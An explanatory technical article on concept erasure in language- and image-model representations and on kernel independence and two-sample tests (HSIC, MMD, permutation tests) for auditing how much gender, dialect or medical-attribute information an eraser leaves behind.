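# Kernel independence tests and two-sample tests for concept information left after erasure

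## Concept erasure and the dependence that linear checks miss

Concept erasure removes information about a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from the vectors that a machine-learning model computes for its inputs. A language model, for example, represents a biography or a tweet as a vector of several hundred or several thousand activations. Developers often feed these vectors into smaller models that sort, rank or predict, but the vectors also contain much information that the task does not need. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that builds a résumé screener and wants to keep the candidate's gender out of the hiring decision. The organisation usually cannot remove gender by deleting one coordinate of the vector, because no single coordinate holds the information.

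The concept label C is the attribute to remove. An eraser is a map fitted on labelled examples and then applied to every representation. Its output Z is the erased representation. A probe is a classifier trained to predict C from Z. If the probe does no better than always guessing the more common class, researchers often report that the eraser worked, but whether that conclusion is sound depends a great deal on the probe.

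Replacing every vector with random numbers would prevent any probe from recovering C, but it would also destroy all the other information in the representation. Practical erasers are therefore designed to change the vectors as little as possible, so traces of C may remain.

### Why remove gender or dialect

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, describe two datasets that are common in this literature. Bias in Bios holds about 399,000 web biographies, each labeled with a binary gender and one of 28 occupations. DIAL holds 176,000 tweets, each labeled as happy or sad and as African-American English or Standard American English. Papers often call the second DIAL label "race". Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that this label is a proxy based on dialect and that the tweets' writers did not report their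 race.

Researchers usually erase a concept to make a model fairer. A classifier that predicts occupations from biographies may recognise male surgeons more reliably than female ones, and erasing gender can narrow the gap. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, tested this on representations from BERT, an early Google language model. Erasure reduced the typical gap between the sexes in how often the classifier recognised an occupation correctly from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Researchers also erase concepts to study models. If removing part-of-speech information makes a model's predictions much worse, the model was probably relying on it.

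Privacy is a third, more demanding motive. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays instead of the images. The recipients need to detect a collapsed lung but should not learn whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. In the résumé case, the developer chooses the model that will use the erased vectors and could reasonably check only that model. A hospital that releases its vectors can't limit the check this way, because a recipient can train any classifier on them.

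For all of these uses, Simai and colleagues caution that erasure does not guarantee fairness, because the attribute may be entangled with content needed for the task, and incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

### Linear guardedness: equal means

The best-understood erasers protect against linear probes, which predict C from a weighted sum of Z's coordinates plus a constant. Linear guardedness means that no linear probe on Z has a lower average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) than the best constant prediction. The definition covers every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

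Belrose and colleagues proved that this property holds exactly when the mean of Z is the same in every class. Equal means are sufficient because, by Jensen's inequality, a linear probe's average convex loss within a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the class means coincide, the probe makes the same prediction at each of them, so a constant does as well as any linear probe. Equal means are also necessary. If a constant is the best linear prediction under the logistic loss, no small change to any weight can reduce the loss, and this condition implies that the class means are equal. The class means are equal exactly when every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with C.

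The eraser based on this result, also called LEACE, first rescales the representation so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. It then projects out the directions that correlate with C (a single direction when C is binary) and undoes the rescaling. Among all affine maps that equalise the class means, this eraser changes the representation least in mean squared distance.

As He and colleagues note, the guarantee that the means agree exactly holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. On fresh data, the means will differ a little. An auditor therefore learns nothing new from a linear probe that performs at chance on the fitting data.

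Less obviously, a concept hidden from linear probes can still leak through models that people think of as linear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a linear classifier with two output classes cannot leak a guarded binary concept through its predictions, but a classifier with more output classes can. The paper's counterexample has four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane, with opposite quadrants sharing a concept value. The two concept classes have the same mean, so a linear probe for the concept fails. But a four-class softmax classifier (multiclass logistic regression) can learn to predict the quadrant, which determines the concept. A 28-way occupation classifier trained on gender-erased biographies could leak gender in the same way.

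### Independence: equal distributions

The stronger goal is independence, which means that the distribution of Z, including its mean, spread and correlations between coordinates, is the same for every value of C. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can then beat the base rate. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the erased representation and the concept, which is equivalent to independence.

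A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the two goals are. Suppose the examples are split equally between two classes, and Z is normally distributed with mean 0 in both, but with variance 1 in class 0 and variance 4 in class 1. The means are equal, so Z is linearly guarded. Given enough data, logistic regression on Z converges to a weight of zero, outputs a probability of one half for every example, and achieves 50% accuracy.

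A better rule is easy to find, because class 1 is more spread out. Values near zero suggest class 0 and values far from zero suggest class 1. The best place to draw the line is where the two densities cross. Leaving out a constant that they share, the densities are exp(−z²/2) for class 0 and ½·exp(−z²/8) for class 1. Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives

3z²/8 = ln 2, so z² ≈ 1.85 and z ≈ ±1.36.

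The interval between −1.36 and 1.36 has probability 0.826 under class 0 and 0.503 under class 1. The difference, about 0.32, is the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. No other set of values gives a larger difference, because this interval contains exactly the points where class 0 has the higher density.

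With balanced classes, TV determines the best accuracy a probe can reach. Suppose a probe guesses class 0 when Z falls in some set A and class 1 otherwise. Its accuracy is half the probability of A under class 0 plus half the probability of the complement of A under class 1. This equals 1/2 plus half the difference between the probabilities of A under class 0 and class 1. The largest possible difference is TV, so the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the equivalent result for error, 1/2 − TV/2, and calls it folklore. In the example, the best probe is right on 82.6% of class 0 and 49.7% of class 1, which averages to about 66%.

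Linear guardedness does not guarantee that every linear cut-off has exactly 50% accuracy, because it concerns convex losses and raw accuracy is not one. An auditor who searched directly for the best single cut-off could guess class 1 whenever Z exceeds 1.36 and class 0 otherwise. That rule is right on 91.3% of class 0 and 24.8% of class 1, or about 58% overall. Probes fitted in the usual way do not search for this cut-off.

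The mean of z² is 1 in class 0 and 4 in class 1, and logistic regression with z² as its input recovers the 66% rule exactly. Kernel methods rest on the idea that a dependence invisible in the means of the original coordinates shows up in the means of a suitable function of them.

Such differences survive erasure in real models. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied LEACE to representations from 13 language models for each of three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They then trained a small neural network from scratch on the erased vectors. Its accuracy on held-out data averaged roughly 19 percentage points above the majority-class guess across the 39 combinations, and was within half a point of that guess in only five. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy, so most of the excess comes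 from the other two concepts. Avitan and colleagues also removed the largest differences in covariance between the classes, the kind of difference in the N(0,1) and N(0,4) example. The network's accuracy still averaged about 9 points above the majority-class guess.

Newer erasers aim for independence itself. Saillenfest and Lemberger look for a projection after which the distributions for the different classes match, a much stronger requirement than equal means. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train an eraser to reduce a measure of nonlinear dependence. Simai and colleagues combine such a penalty with a network that must reconstruct the original vector from Z and C, but they acknowledge that training on finite samples does not guarantee independence in the population. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no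 one can block every nonlinear probe without wrecking the representation unless they know in detail how the data were generated. They also observe that a representation could in principle hold a concept in an encrypted form that is practically impossible to decode. Independence rules out even that, so no finite list of failed probes can establish independence.

### What a statistical test adds

Suppose a probe scores 54% on held-out examples from two equally common classes. The accuracy alone does not show whether this is leakage or luck. Guessing scores 54% or more about 14% of the time on 200 examples, but only about twice in 10,000 tries on 2,000 examples. A hypothesis test sets a threshold for chance that accounts for sample size. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas (2016) remarks that analysts who check whether a classifier beats random guessing are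 already carrying out such a test, knowingly or not.

The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that Z and C are independent. The analyst computes a statistic, a single number that tends to be larger when the two are dependent. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. The analyst rejects independence if the p-value is below the level, usually 0.05, which caps the rate of false alarms when Z and C are independent. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist that the analyst must fix this cut-off before seeing the data, and that the p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation as well as on the null hypothesis. People often overlook both points. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic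 review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of such results are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

Power is the probability that a test rejects independence when a given dependence is present. It depends on both the dependence and the sample size. In the running example, the ideal probe has a long-run accuracy of 66%. With 20 held-out examples, it must get at least 15 right to reject independence at the 0.05 level, which happens only about 28% of the time. With 100 examples it needs 59, and the power rises to about 94%. A test that compares only the two class means would reject about 5% of the time however large the sample, because the means are equal.

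An auditor seldom knows in advance which kind of difference to look for, but using a probe always means choosing a family of functions, such as linear functions or small neural networks. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore define guardedness relative to a family of probes. Kernel statistics avoid this choice. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two points and implicitly defines a set of features, often an infinite one. With a suitable kernel, the population value of the statistic is zero only if there is no dependence of any form.

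Three tests carry most of the work:

- The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average kernel features of Z in one class and in another.
- The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures the covariance between kernel features of Z and of C, and so it also suits labels with many values.
- In a classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed in detail, the analyst trains a classifier to tell the classes apart and checks whether its held-out accuracy exceeds chance.

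*Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) explains that HSIC is an MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. At the population level, neither MMD nor HSIC depends on a choice of probe family, but on a finite sample the kernel still makes some differences between the classes much easier to detect than others.

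## Setting up the test: data, units and the null hypothesis

Before computing any of these statistics, an auditor has to decide which examples to test, what counts as one observation and which kind of independence to test. Mistakes in these choices can make an ineffective eraser pass or an effective one fail, and a better kernel or classifier will not correct them.

### Test on data the eraser has not seen

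With a linear kernel, the MMD is the distance between the class means. LEACE makes those means equal on its fitting data, so the MMD there is zero whatever else Z contains. Every shuffle of the labels gives a value at least as large, so the p-value is 1.

A Gaussian kernel also responds to differences other than the means, but the data used to fit the eraser are still unsuitable for the test. A permutation test checks whether the statistic is larger for the real labels than for shuffled ones. The eraser has used the real labels to cancel the difference in means, while shuffled labels still produce a small difference by chance. This lowers the statistic for the real labels relative to the shuffled ones, so the test can miss leakage.

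He and colleagues measured how misleading the fitting data can be. They applied LEACE to four image models' representations of CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the attribute gets a higher score than a random example without it (0.5 is chance). Linear probes trained and scored on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every case. On photographs of people who were not in the fitting data, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

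Their split is a good template. One part of the data is used to fit the eraser, another to train the probes, and a third only for the final evaluation, with no person in more than one part. A test with a fixed kernel doesn't need the training part, but a test that learns its kernel or classifier does. The eraser must not change after it is fitted, because the null hypothesis is about that specific map, applied to new examples from the same population.

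### What a fitted eraser leaves behind

He and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude argument for how far apart the class means remain in the population when the eraser has estimated them from a finite sample. Rescale the d coordinates of the representation so that within each class they are roughly uncorrelated and have variance 1 (whitened coordinates). Let δ be the true difference between the class means, and δ + ξ the difference estimated from n fitting examples, a share p of which belong to one class. The two means rest on np and n(1−p) examples, so each coordinate of the error ξ has variance

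1/(np) + 1/(n(1−p)) = 1/(np(1−p)).

The eraser deletes the direction of δ + ξ. Since δ equals (δ + ξ) − ξ, all that survives of δ is the part of −ξ at right angles to the deleted direction. That part has d − 1 coordinates, so its squared length is about

(d−1)/(np(1−p)).

If the original difference is large relative to the estimation error, its size does not affect the residual. A concept that the model encoded very strongly then leaves the same residual as one that it encoded moderately.

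All the image models in the study have width d = 768. With n = 10,000 fitting examples and p = 0.5, the squared difference is 767/2,500, or about 0.31. If the classes are Gaussian, a linear score pointing exactly along the residual has an AUROC of Φ(√(0.31/2)) ≈ 0.65, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.22 and an accuracy of about 61%. If the smaller class had one example in ten, the AUROC would be 0.74. With balanced classes, lowering the AUROC to 0.55 would take about 97,000 fitting examples.

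He and colleagues warn that a trained attacker achieves less than this, because it must estimate the residual's direction from its own data. They use the figure only as a rough upper reference.

A fitted eraser rarely leaves the representation exactly independent of the concept, so the null hypothesis is almost always false, if only slightly, and a suitable test with enough new data will reject it. A rejection on a very large test set may therefore reflect only estimation error. If the test set is small, the test may fail to reject only because it could not detect a residual of this size.

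### Grouped data and exchangeability

A permutation test requires the examples to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that shuffling the labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020) note in *Optimal Rates for Independence Testing via U-Statistic Permutation Tests* that the test needs only this assumption to keep its false-alarm rate at or below the chosen significance level at any sample size. Independent draws satisfy the assumption, but tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model processes) from the same document usually don't, because they share a topic and a writer. Their vectors therefore resemble one another, and if C is the writer's gender, they also share a label. Several texts by one author, several X-rays of one patient and near-duplicate web pages cause the same problem.

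Suppose an auditor has 100 documents of 50 tokens each, half by women and half by men. One coordinate of Z is unrelated to gender, but its values have a correlation of 0.1 between tokens of the same document. The variance of the difference between the class means is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times what it would be for 5,000 independent tokens. Shuffling the labels token by token reproduces only the smaller variance, so a test of this difference at the 0.05 level would falsely reject the null hypothesis about 42% of the time.

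*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) reports the same effect in simulated data on families. Free shuffling produced too many false positives when relatives resembled each other in both the measurement and the explanatory variable, but remained valid when only one of the two ran in families. In brain scans from a study of twins and siblings, tests with free shuffling linked four small brain regions to height, weight or body mass index, but none of the four remained significant when the shuffles respected family structure.

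A language model's responses to the same prompt can also be correlated. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates that treating such responses as independent would inflate the effective sample size of one of its measurements more than a hundredfold. If the observations in a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out.

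The right remedy depends on how the labels fall:

- If all members of a group share a label, the auditor can shuffle labels between whole groups. The groups must have the same size and internal structure, which for documents usually means drawing the same number of tokens from each.
- Keeping one randomly chosen example per group is simpler and also works for groups of unequal size, but it discards data. Averaging each document's tokens into one vector discards less, but it changes the object of the test from the tokens to their averages.
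- If labels vary within a group, as when each biography appears once with "he" and once with "she", the auditor can shuffle within groups. This tests for dependence inside the groups and ignores differences between them.

Winkler and colleagues found that restricted shuffling reduced power slightly, and more in some small or complicated designs. Having very few groups also limits how small the p-value can be. With three documents in each class, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

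For data that form one long sequence with no natural groups, *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) replaces shuffling with random multipliers that are correlated between neighbouring positions, which preserves the dependence along the sequence. In simulations with 1,000 observations, *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) found that the false-positive rate of ordinary shuffling became very large as neighbouring observations grew more alike, while that of the wild bootstrap stayed within the significance level. The method assumes that dependence fades with distance. Dependence caused by a topic shared across a whole document doesn't fade, so shuffling whole documents is safer where there are enough of them.

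Groups also matter for the data split. If near-duplicates of a biography appear on both sides, the test data are no longer independent of the data used to fit the eraser.

### Independence overall and within each task label

The null hypothesis so far has been that Z and C are independent in the whole population. Auditors often care instead about conditional independence, which means that Z and C are independent among examples with the same task label Y. In the hospital example, Y is the diagnosis. Most patients with a chest tube also have a collapsed lung, so any representation that reveals the diagnosis reveals something about the tube. The hospital may want to know whether Z reveals anything about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does.

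Neither property implies the other. Imagine 200 patients and two ways of reducing each X-ray to a single binary value Z:

| Collapsed lung (Y) | Chest tube (C) | Patients | Release A: number with Z = 1 | Release B: number with Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| yes | no | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| no | yes | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | 80 | 0 | 30 |

In release A, Z is a copy of the diagnosis. It is 1 for 80 of the 100 patients with a tube and for 20 of the 100 without, so Z and C are dependent. But Z never varies among patients with the same diagnosis, so it adds no information about C once the diagnosis is known. In release B, Z is 1 for exactly 50 patients in each tube group, so a test of overall independence has no dependence to detect. But every patient with a collapsed lung and Z = 0 has a tube, so Z still gives information about C when the diagnosis is known.

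He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever Y and C are associated. If Z and C are independent given Y, the probability of any event concerning Z differs between the two classes of C by β(a₁ − a₀). Here a₁ and a₀ are the event's probabilities when Y is 1 and 0, and β is the difference between the classes in how often Y = 1 (0.6 in the table). Overall independence requires this product to be zero for every event. Since β is not zero, a₁ must equal a₀, so Z contains no information about the diagnosis either. A useful release can therefore have only one of the two kinds of independence.

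Their main medical dataset, CANDID-PTX, has 19,237 chest X-rays. A collapsed lung appears in 3,196, a chest tube in 1,423 and both in 1,253, so β is about 0.77. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the best attacker without access to the diagnosis reached 0.804 on new patients. An attacker who also had the diagnosis reached 0.771 within diagnosis groups, where chance is 0.5 and the researchers' noise threshold was 0.578. The release therefore disclosed information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, which an auditor who compared only 0.804 with 0.886 would miss. On CelebA, the averages corresponding to 0.771 were 0.860 to 0.900 after LEACE.

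A test of overall independence would have failed the X-ray release, since 0.804 is far above chance, but it can't separate the permitted inference from the rest. He and colleagues also built a version of LEACE that equalises the class means within each diagnosis. Leakage within diagnosis groups was almost unchanged, at 0.767, while a linear probe for collapsed lungs did much better, with an AUROC of 0.865 against 0.731. An overall audit would still rank the new eraser as leakier, at 0.857 against 0.804. The medical evidence covers only one pair of attributes, and only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, but the CelebA results are consistent with it on leakage.

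### Why conditional tests are harder

When Y takes only a few values, the auditor can split the data by Y and test independence in each group. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that this approach can keep the false positive rate within the chosen level at every sample size and detect any fixed dependence given enough data. Equivalently, the auditor can shuffle C only among examples with the same Y, as He and colleagues do to set their noise threshold.

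Splitting the data into groups makes each sample smaller. Biographies with 28 occupations need 28 groups, some of which may have few women or few men. The eraser's residual also grows when it has to estimate a separate direction in each group. For patients without a collapsed lung, the diagnosis-specific eraser had about 100 tube images to learn from, which puts the reference AUROC above 0.97 by the formula above. The linear attacker reached 0.651, which shows how loose that reference can be.

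Continuous conditioning variables, such as a patient's age or the length of a text, are much harder to handle because the same value may never occur twice, which leaves nothing to shuffle. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate within a chosen level for all continuous distributions, its power cannot exceed that level against any alternative. This is because the dependence can be confined to the far decimal places of the conditioning variable, where no finite sample can distinguish it from independence. Sutherland shows that when the requirement on false alarms is relaxed, some tests have useful power against many alternatives, but none detects every dependence, even with unlimited data.

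Practical tests therefore add assumptions, for example that the distribution of Z changes smoothly with age. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) finds that the main difficulty for kernel methods is estimating how average kernel features change with the conditioning variable. An auditor who sorts ages into bands avoids that estimation, but dependence within a band may then come from the remaining differences in age.

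### Erasers that use the label, and labels that are wrong

Ordinary LEACE needs labels only during fitting. Belrose and colleagues also derive a version, Oracle LEACE, that uses each example's label when applied. It shifts every vector by an amount that depends on its class, so that the class means coincide, and it changes the vectors less than ordinary LEACE does. But the shift can reveal the label. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, with mean 0.8 in class 1 and 0.2 in class 0, and the classes are equally common. The best guess from this coordinate is right 80% of the time. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.3 in class 1 and adds 0.3 in class 0. Both means are now 0.5, but class 1 has the values −0.3 and 0.7 and class 0 has 0.3 and 1.3, so a probe can identify the class every time.

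He and colleagues found a related failure in a method for chest X-rays that subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube. Part of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so the method subtracts too much among patients with the same diagnosis. Within diagnosis groups, a neural network's AUROC for the tube was 0.066 to 0.142 higher after the subtraction than on the raw representations.

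To test such an eraser, the auditor should apply it once, as in deployment, and then shuffle only the labels given to the test. If the eraser will receive predicted labels in deployment, it should receive them here too, while the test uses the true labels.

True labels may contain errors. If these errors are random and unrelated to Z within each class, the test keeps its level but loses power. With balanced classes and a share e of the labels flipped in each class, the difference between the two observed distributions is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Flipping 10% of the labels in the N(0,1) and N(0,4) example cuts the total variation distance from 0.32 to 0.26 and the squared MMD to 64% of its value. In the earlier calculation, the same errors in the fitting data would raise the eraser's squared residual from about 0.31 to about 0.48.

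Errors related to Z are more serious. When a classifier assigned dialect labels from the words in a tweet, Z may depend on the classifier's mistakes even if Z is independent of the writer's actual dialect. He and colleagues chose CANDID-PTX partly because experts marked the chest tubes on the images, whereas several larger X-ray datasets take their labels from written reports.

### Testing many layers or concepts

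An auditor who tests 32 layers for three concepts runs 96 tests. If every null hypothesis were true and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level would exceed 99%. Holm's correction limits that chance to 5%, even if the tests are dependent. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/96, the next with 0.05/95 and so on, rejecting each null hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its threshold. A permutation p-value cannot be smaller than one divided by the number of shuffles plus one, so each test needs at least 1,919 shuffles to reach 0.05/96.

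Correcting for multiple tests can change a study's conclusions. On CelebA, He et al. predicted that their task-specific eraser would reduce one part of the accuracy loss that LEACE causes. The p-values for the four image models were between 0.014 and 0.039, but Holm's correction for twelve tests raised them to between 0.056 and 0.109, and He et al. counted the prediction as failed.

Neighbouring layers often contain nearly the same information, which makes Holm's correction stricter than necessary. Winkler and colleagues describe an alternative for brain images, where thousands of measurements are correlated. The analyst applies the same shuffle of the labels to all the measurements, records the largest statistic from each shuffle, and compares every statistic from the unshuffled labels with the distribution of these maxima. For layers, the auditor should first put the statistics on a common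 scale, because otherwise the layer with the largest typical values will set the threshold for all the others.

Both corrections guard against false reports of leakage but make real leakage harder to detect. Adding enough irrelevant concepts to the list could turn a significant leak into a non-significant one, so the auditor should fix the list before seeing any results. If the auditor instead wants to show that the remaining dependence is small in every layer, each layer must pass its own test at the 0.05 level, and no further correction is necessary. He et al. applied this rule, called an intersection–union test, to a two-part hypothesis by taking the larger of the two p-values.

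## HSIC and MMD: the statistics and the permutation test

After choosing which examples to test and how to shuffle them, the auditor computes MMD or HSIC. For a binary concept, the two statistics are the same up to a constant factor.

### From a kernel to average features

A similarity score k(z, z′) is a kernel if some feature map φ maps each representation to a list of numbers so that k(z, z′) equals the inner product of φ(z) and φ(z′), the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, when z is a single number, the kernel zz′ + (zz′)² has the feature map φ(z) = (z, z²).

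The list can be infinite. The Gaussian kernel is

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2σ²)),

where σ is the bandwidth. In one dimension with σ = 1, a power-series expansion shows that its features are exp(−z²/2)·zʲ/√(j!) for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Nobody has to compute these features, because a single exponential gives their inner product.

The mean embedding μ_P of a distribution P is the average of φ(Z) when Z follows P. In the running example, class 0 is N(0,1) and class 1 is N(0,4). With the features z and z², their mean embeddings are (0, 1) and (0, 4), which differ even though the class means are equal. When there are infinitely many features, it is easier to think of the mean embedding as a function, where μ_P(t) is the average similarity between a point t and a random draw from P. For the Gaussian kernel, this function is a smoothed and rescaled copy of P's density.

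### MMD as a distance between mean embeddings

The MMD between P and Q is the length of μ_P − μ_Q. Expanding the square, as Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, do, removes the features and leaves only kernel values:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them.

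The running example has an exact answer. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with some variance v, and the average of the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 is then 1/√(1 + v). Two draws from class 0 have v = 2, two draws from class 1 have v = 8, and one draw from each has v = 5. Therefore

MMD² = 1/√3 + 1/√9 − 2/√6 = 0.577 + 0.333 − 0.816 = 0.094.

Most of this comes from the j = 0 feature, exp(−z²/2). It averages 0.707 in class 0 and 0.447 in class 1, so it contributes 0.068. The features with odd j average zero in both classes, so they contribute nothing.

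The MMD is called the "maximum mean discrepancy" because it equals the largest possible difference between the mean of f under P and under Q, among all functions f whose norm in the kernel's function space is at most 1. The function that attains this maximum is called the witness function, and it is proportional to μ_P − μ_Q. In the running example, it is positive between −1.75 and 1.75 and negative outside. The ideal probe switches its guess at ±1.36 because it compares the densities themselves, whereas the witness function compares smoothed copies of them. After a rejection, an auditor can evaluate an estimated witness function on the test examples to find where the classes differ most.

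To estimate MMD² from n₀ examples of class 0 and n₁ of class 1, the auditor replaces the expectations with averages over pairs. The biased estimator is

(1/n₀²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n₁²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(n₀n₁)) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums include each example paired with itself. A Gaussian kernel gives such a pair a similarity of 1, so the estimate is too large on average. In the running example, with 100 examples per class, its expected value is 0.105 instead of 0.094. If both classes were N(0,1), it would average 0.0085 instead of zero. The unbiased estimator leaves out the self-pairs and divides the first two sums by n₀(n₀ − 1) and n₁(n₁ − 1). It is correct on average, but an individual estimate can be negative.

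### HSIC as a covariance between features

HSIC needs a second kernel l for the labels, with its own feature map ψ. The cross-covariance operator collects the covariance between every feature of Z and every feature of C:

E[(φ(Z) − E φ(Z)) ⊗ (ψ(C) − E ψ(C))],

where ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. With finitely many features this is an ordinary covariance matrix, and HSIC is the sum of its squared entries. With infinitely many, the sum becomes the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of the operator.

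Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, explain why HSIC detects nonlinear dependence. The cross-covariance operator determines the covariance of f(Z) and g(C) for every f and g in the two kernels' function spaces, so if it is zero, no such pair is correlated. Akbari and colleagues describe HSIC as the sum of the operator's squared singular values, the largest singular value being the covariance achieved by the best single pair of functions. Because HSIC includes all the singular values, several weak dependencies can add up to a noticeable total.

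The usual biased estimator from n examples is

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n².

All three matrices have n rows and n columns:

- K holds the similarities between representations, k(zᵢ, zⱼ).
- L holds the similarities between labels, l(cᵢ, cⱼ).
- H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n. Multiplying L by H on both sides subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean and adds back the overall mean, so every row and column of HLH sums to zero. This centring turns average products into covariances.

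The trace is simply the sum of every entry of K times the matching entry of HLH, so the calculation needs no matrix multiplication.

Take four examples from a single coordinate of Z, with values −0.5 and 0.5 in class 0 and −2 and 2 in class 1. With σ = 1, K is:

| | −0.5 (class 0) | 0.5 (class 0) | −2 (class 1) | 2 (class 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (class 0) | 1 | 0.607 | 0.325 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 (class 0) | 0.607 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.325 |
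| −2 (class 1) | 0.325 | 0.044 | 1 | 0.000 |
| 2 (class 1) | 0.044 | 0.325 | 0.000 | 1 |

The entries of L are 1 for pairs with the same label and 0 for other pairs. After centring, they become 0.5 and −0.5. The same-class entries of K sum to 5.214 and the other entries sum to 1.474, so the trace is half the difference between these sums, 1.870, and HSIC is 1.870/16 = 0.117.

This estimator has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. An unbiased version starts from copies of K and L with zeros on the diagonal, K̃ and L̃:

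[Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σ K̃ᵢⱼ)(Σ L̃ᵢⱼ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σ rᵢsᵢ] / (n(n − 3)),

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the sums of row i in K̃ and L̃. Both versions take time proportional to n².

### The two statistics coincide for categorical labels

Suppose C takes a few unordered values. One-hot coding gives each value its own vector, with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, and the corresponding kernel is the one in the four-example calculation: 1 for equal labels and 0 for different ones. Write p_c for the share of examples in class c, P_c for the distribution of Z in that class, and P for its distribution in the whole population, with mean embeddings μ_c and μ. The covariance between φ(Z) and the indicator of class c is

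E[φ(Z)·1(C = c)] − p_c μ = p_c(μ_c − μ).

HSIC adds up the squared lengths of these covariances:

HSIC = Σ p_c² MMD²(P_c, P).

With two classes of shares p and 1 − p, the overall embedding is μ = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀. It follows that μ₁ − μ = (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) and μ₀ − μ = −p(μ₁ − μ₀). Both classes contribute p²(1 − p)² MMD²(P₁, P₀), and therefore

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² MMD²(P₁, P₀).

In the running example p = 1/2, so the factor is 1/8 and HSIC is 0.094/8 = 0.012.

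The same identity holds between the biased estimators, with the sample shares in place of p and 1 − p. Panda, Shen and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing* and point out that the two statistics therefore give the same permutation p-value, because shuffling labels does not change the class sizes and so the factor is the same for every shuffle. An auditor with a binary concept gains nothing by running both. If the classes have equal sizes and the kernel is Gaussian, the unbiased versions rank the shuffles in the same order too, so their bias corrections do not affect the p-value.

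The choice of label kernel is also unimportant for a binary concept, because any kernel that gives equal labels one score and different labels a lower one only multiplies HSIC by the difference between the two scores.

But the factor matters when people compare raw HSIC values. An HSIC of 0.001 corresponds to an MMD² of 0.008 for balanced classes, but to 0.062 if one class has only a tenth of the examples. A low HSIC for a rare attribute may reflect its rarity rather than good erasure. With more than two classes, the weights p_c² have a similar effect within a single statistic, since a class with 1% of the examples has a weight of only 0.0001. Dividing the label kernel by p_c for pairs in class c changes the weights to p_c. The auditor can also compare each class with the rest and correct for multiple tests.

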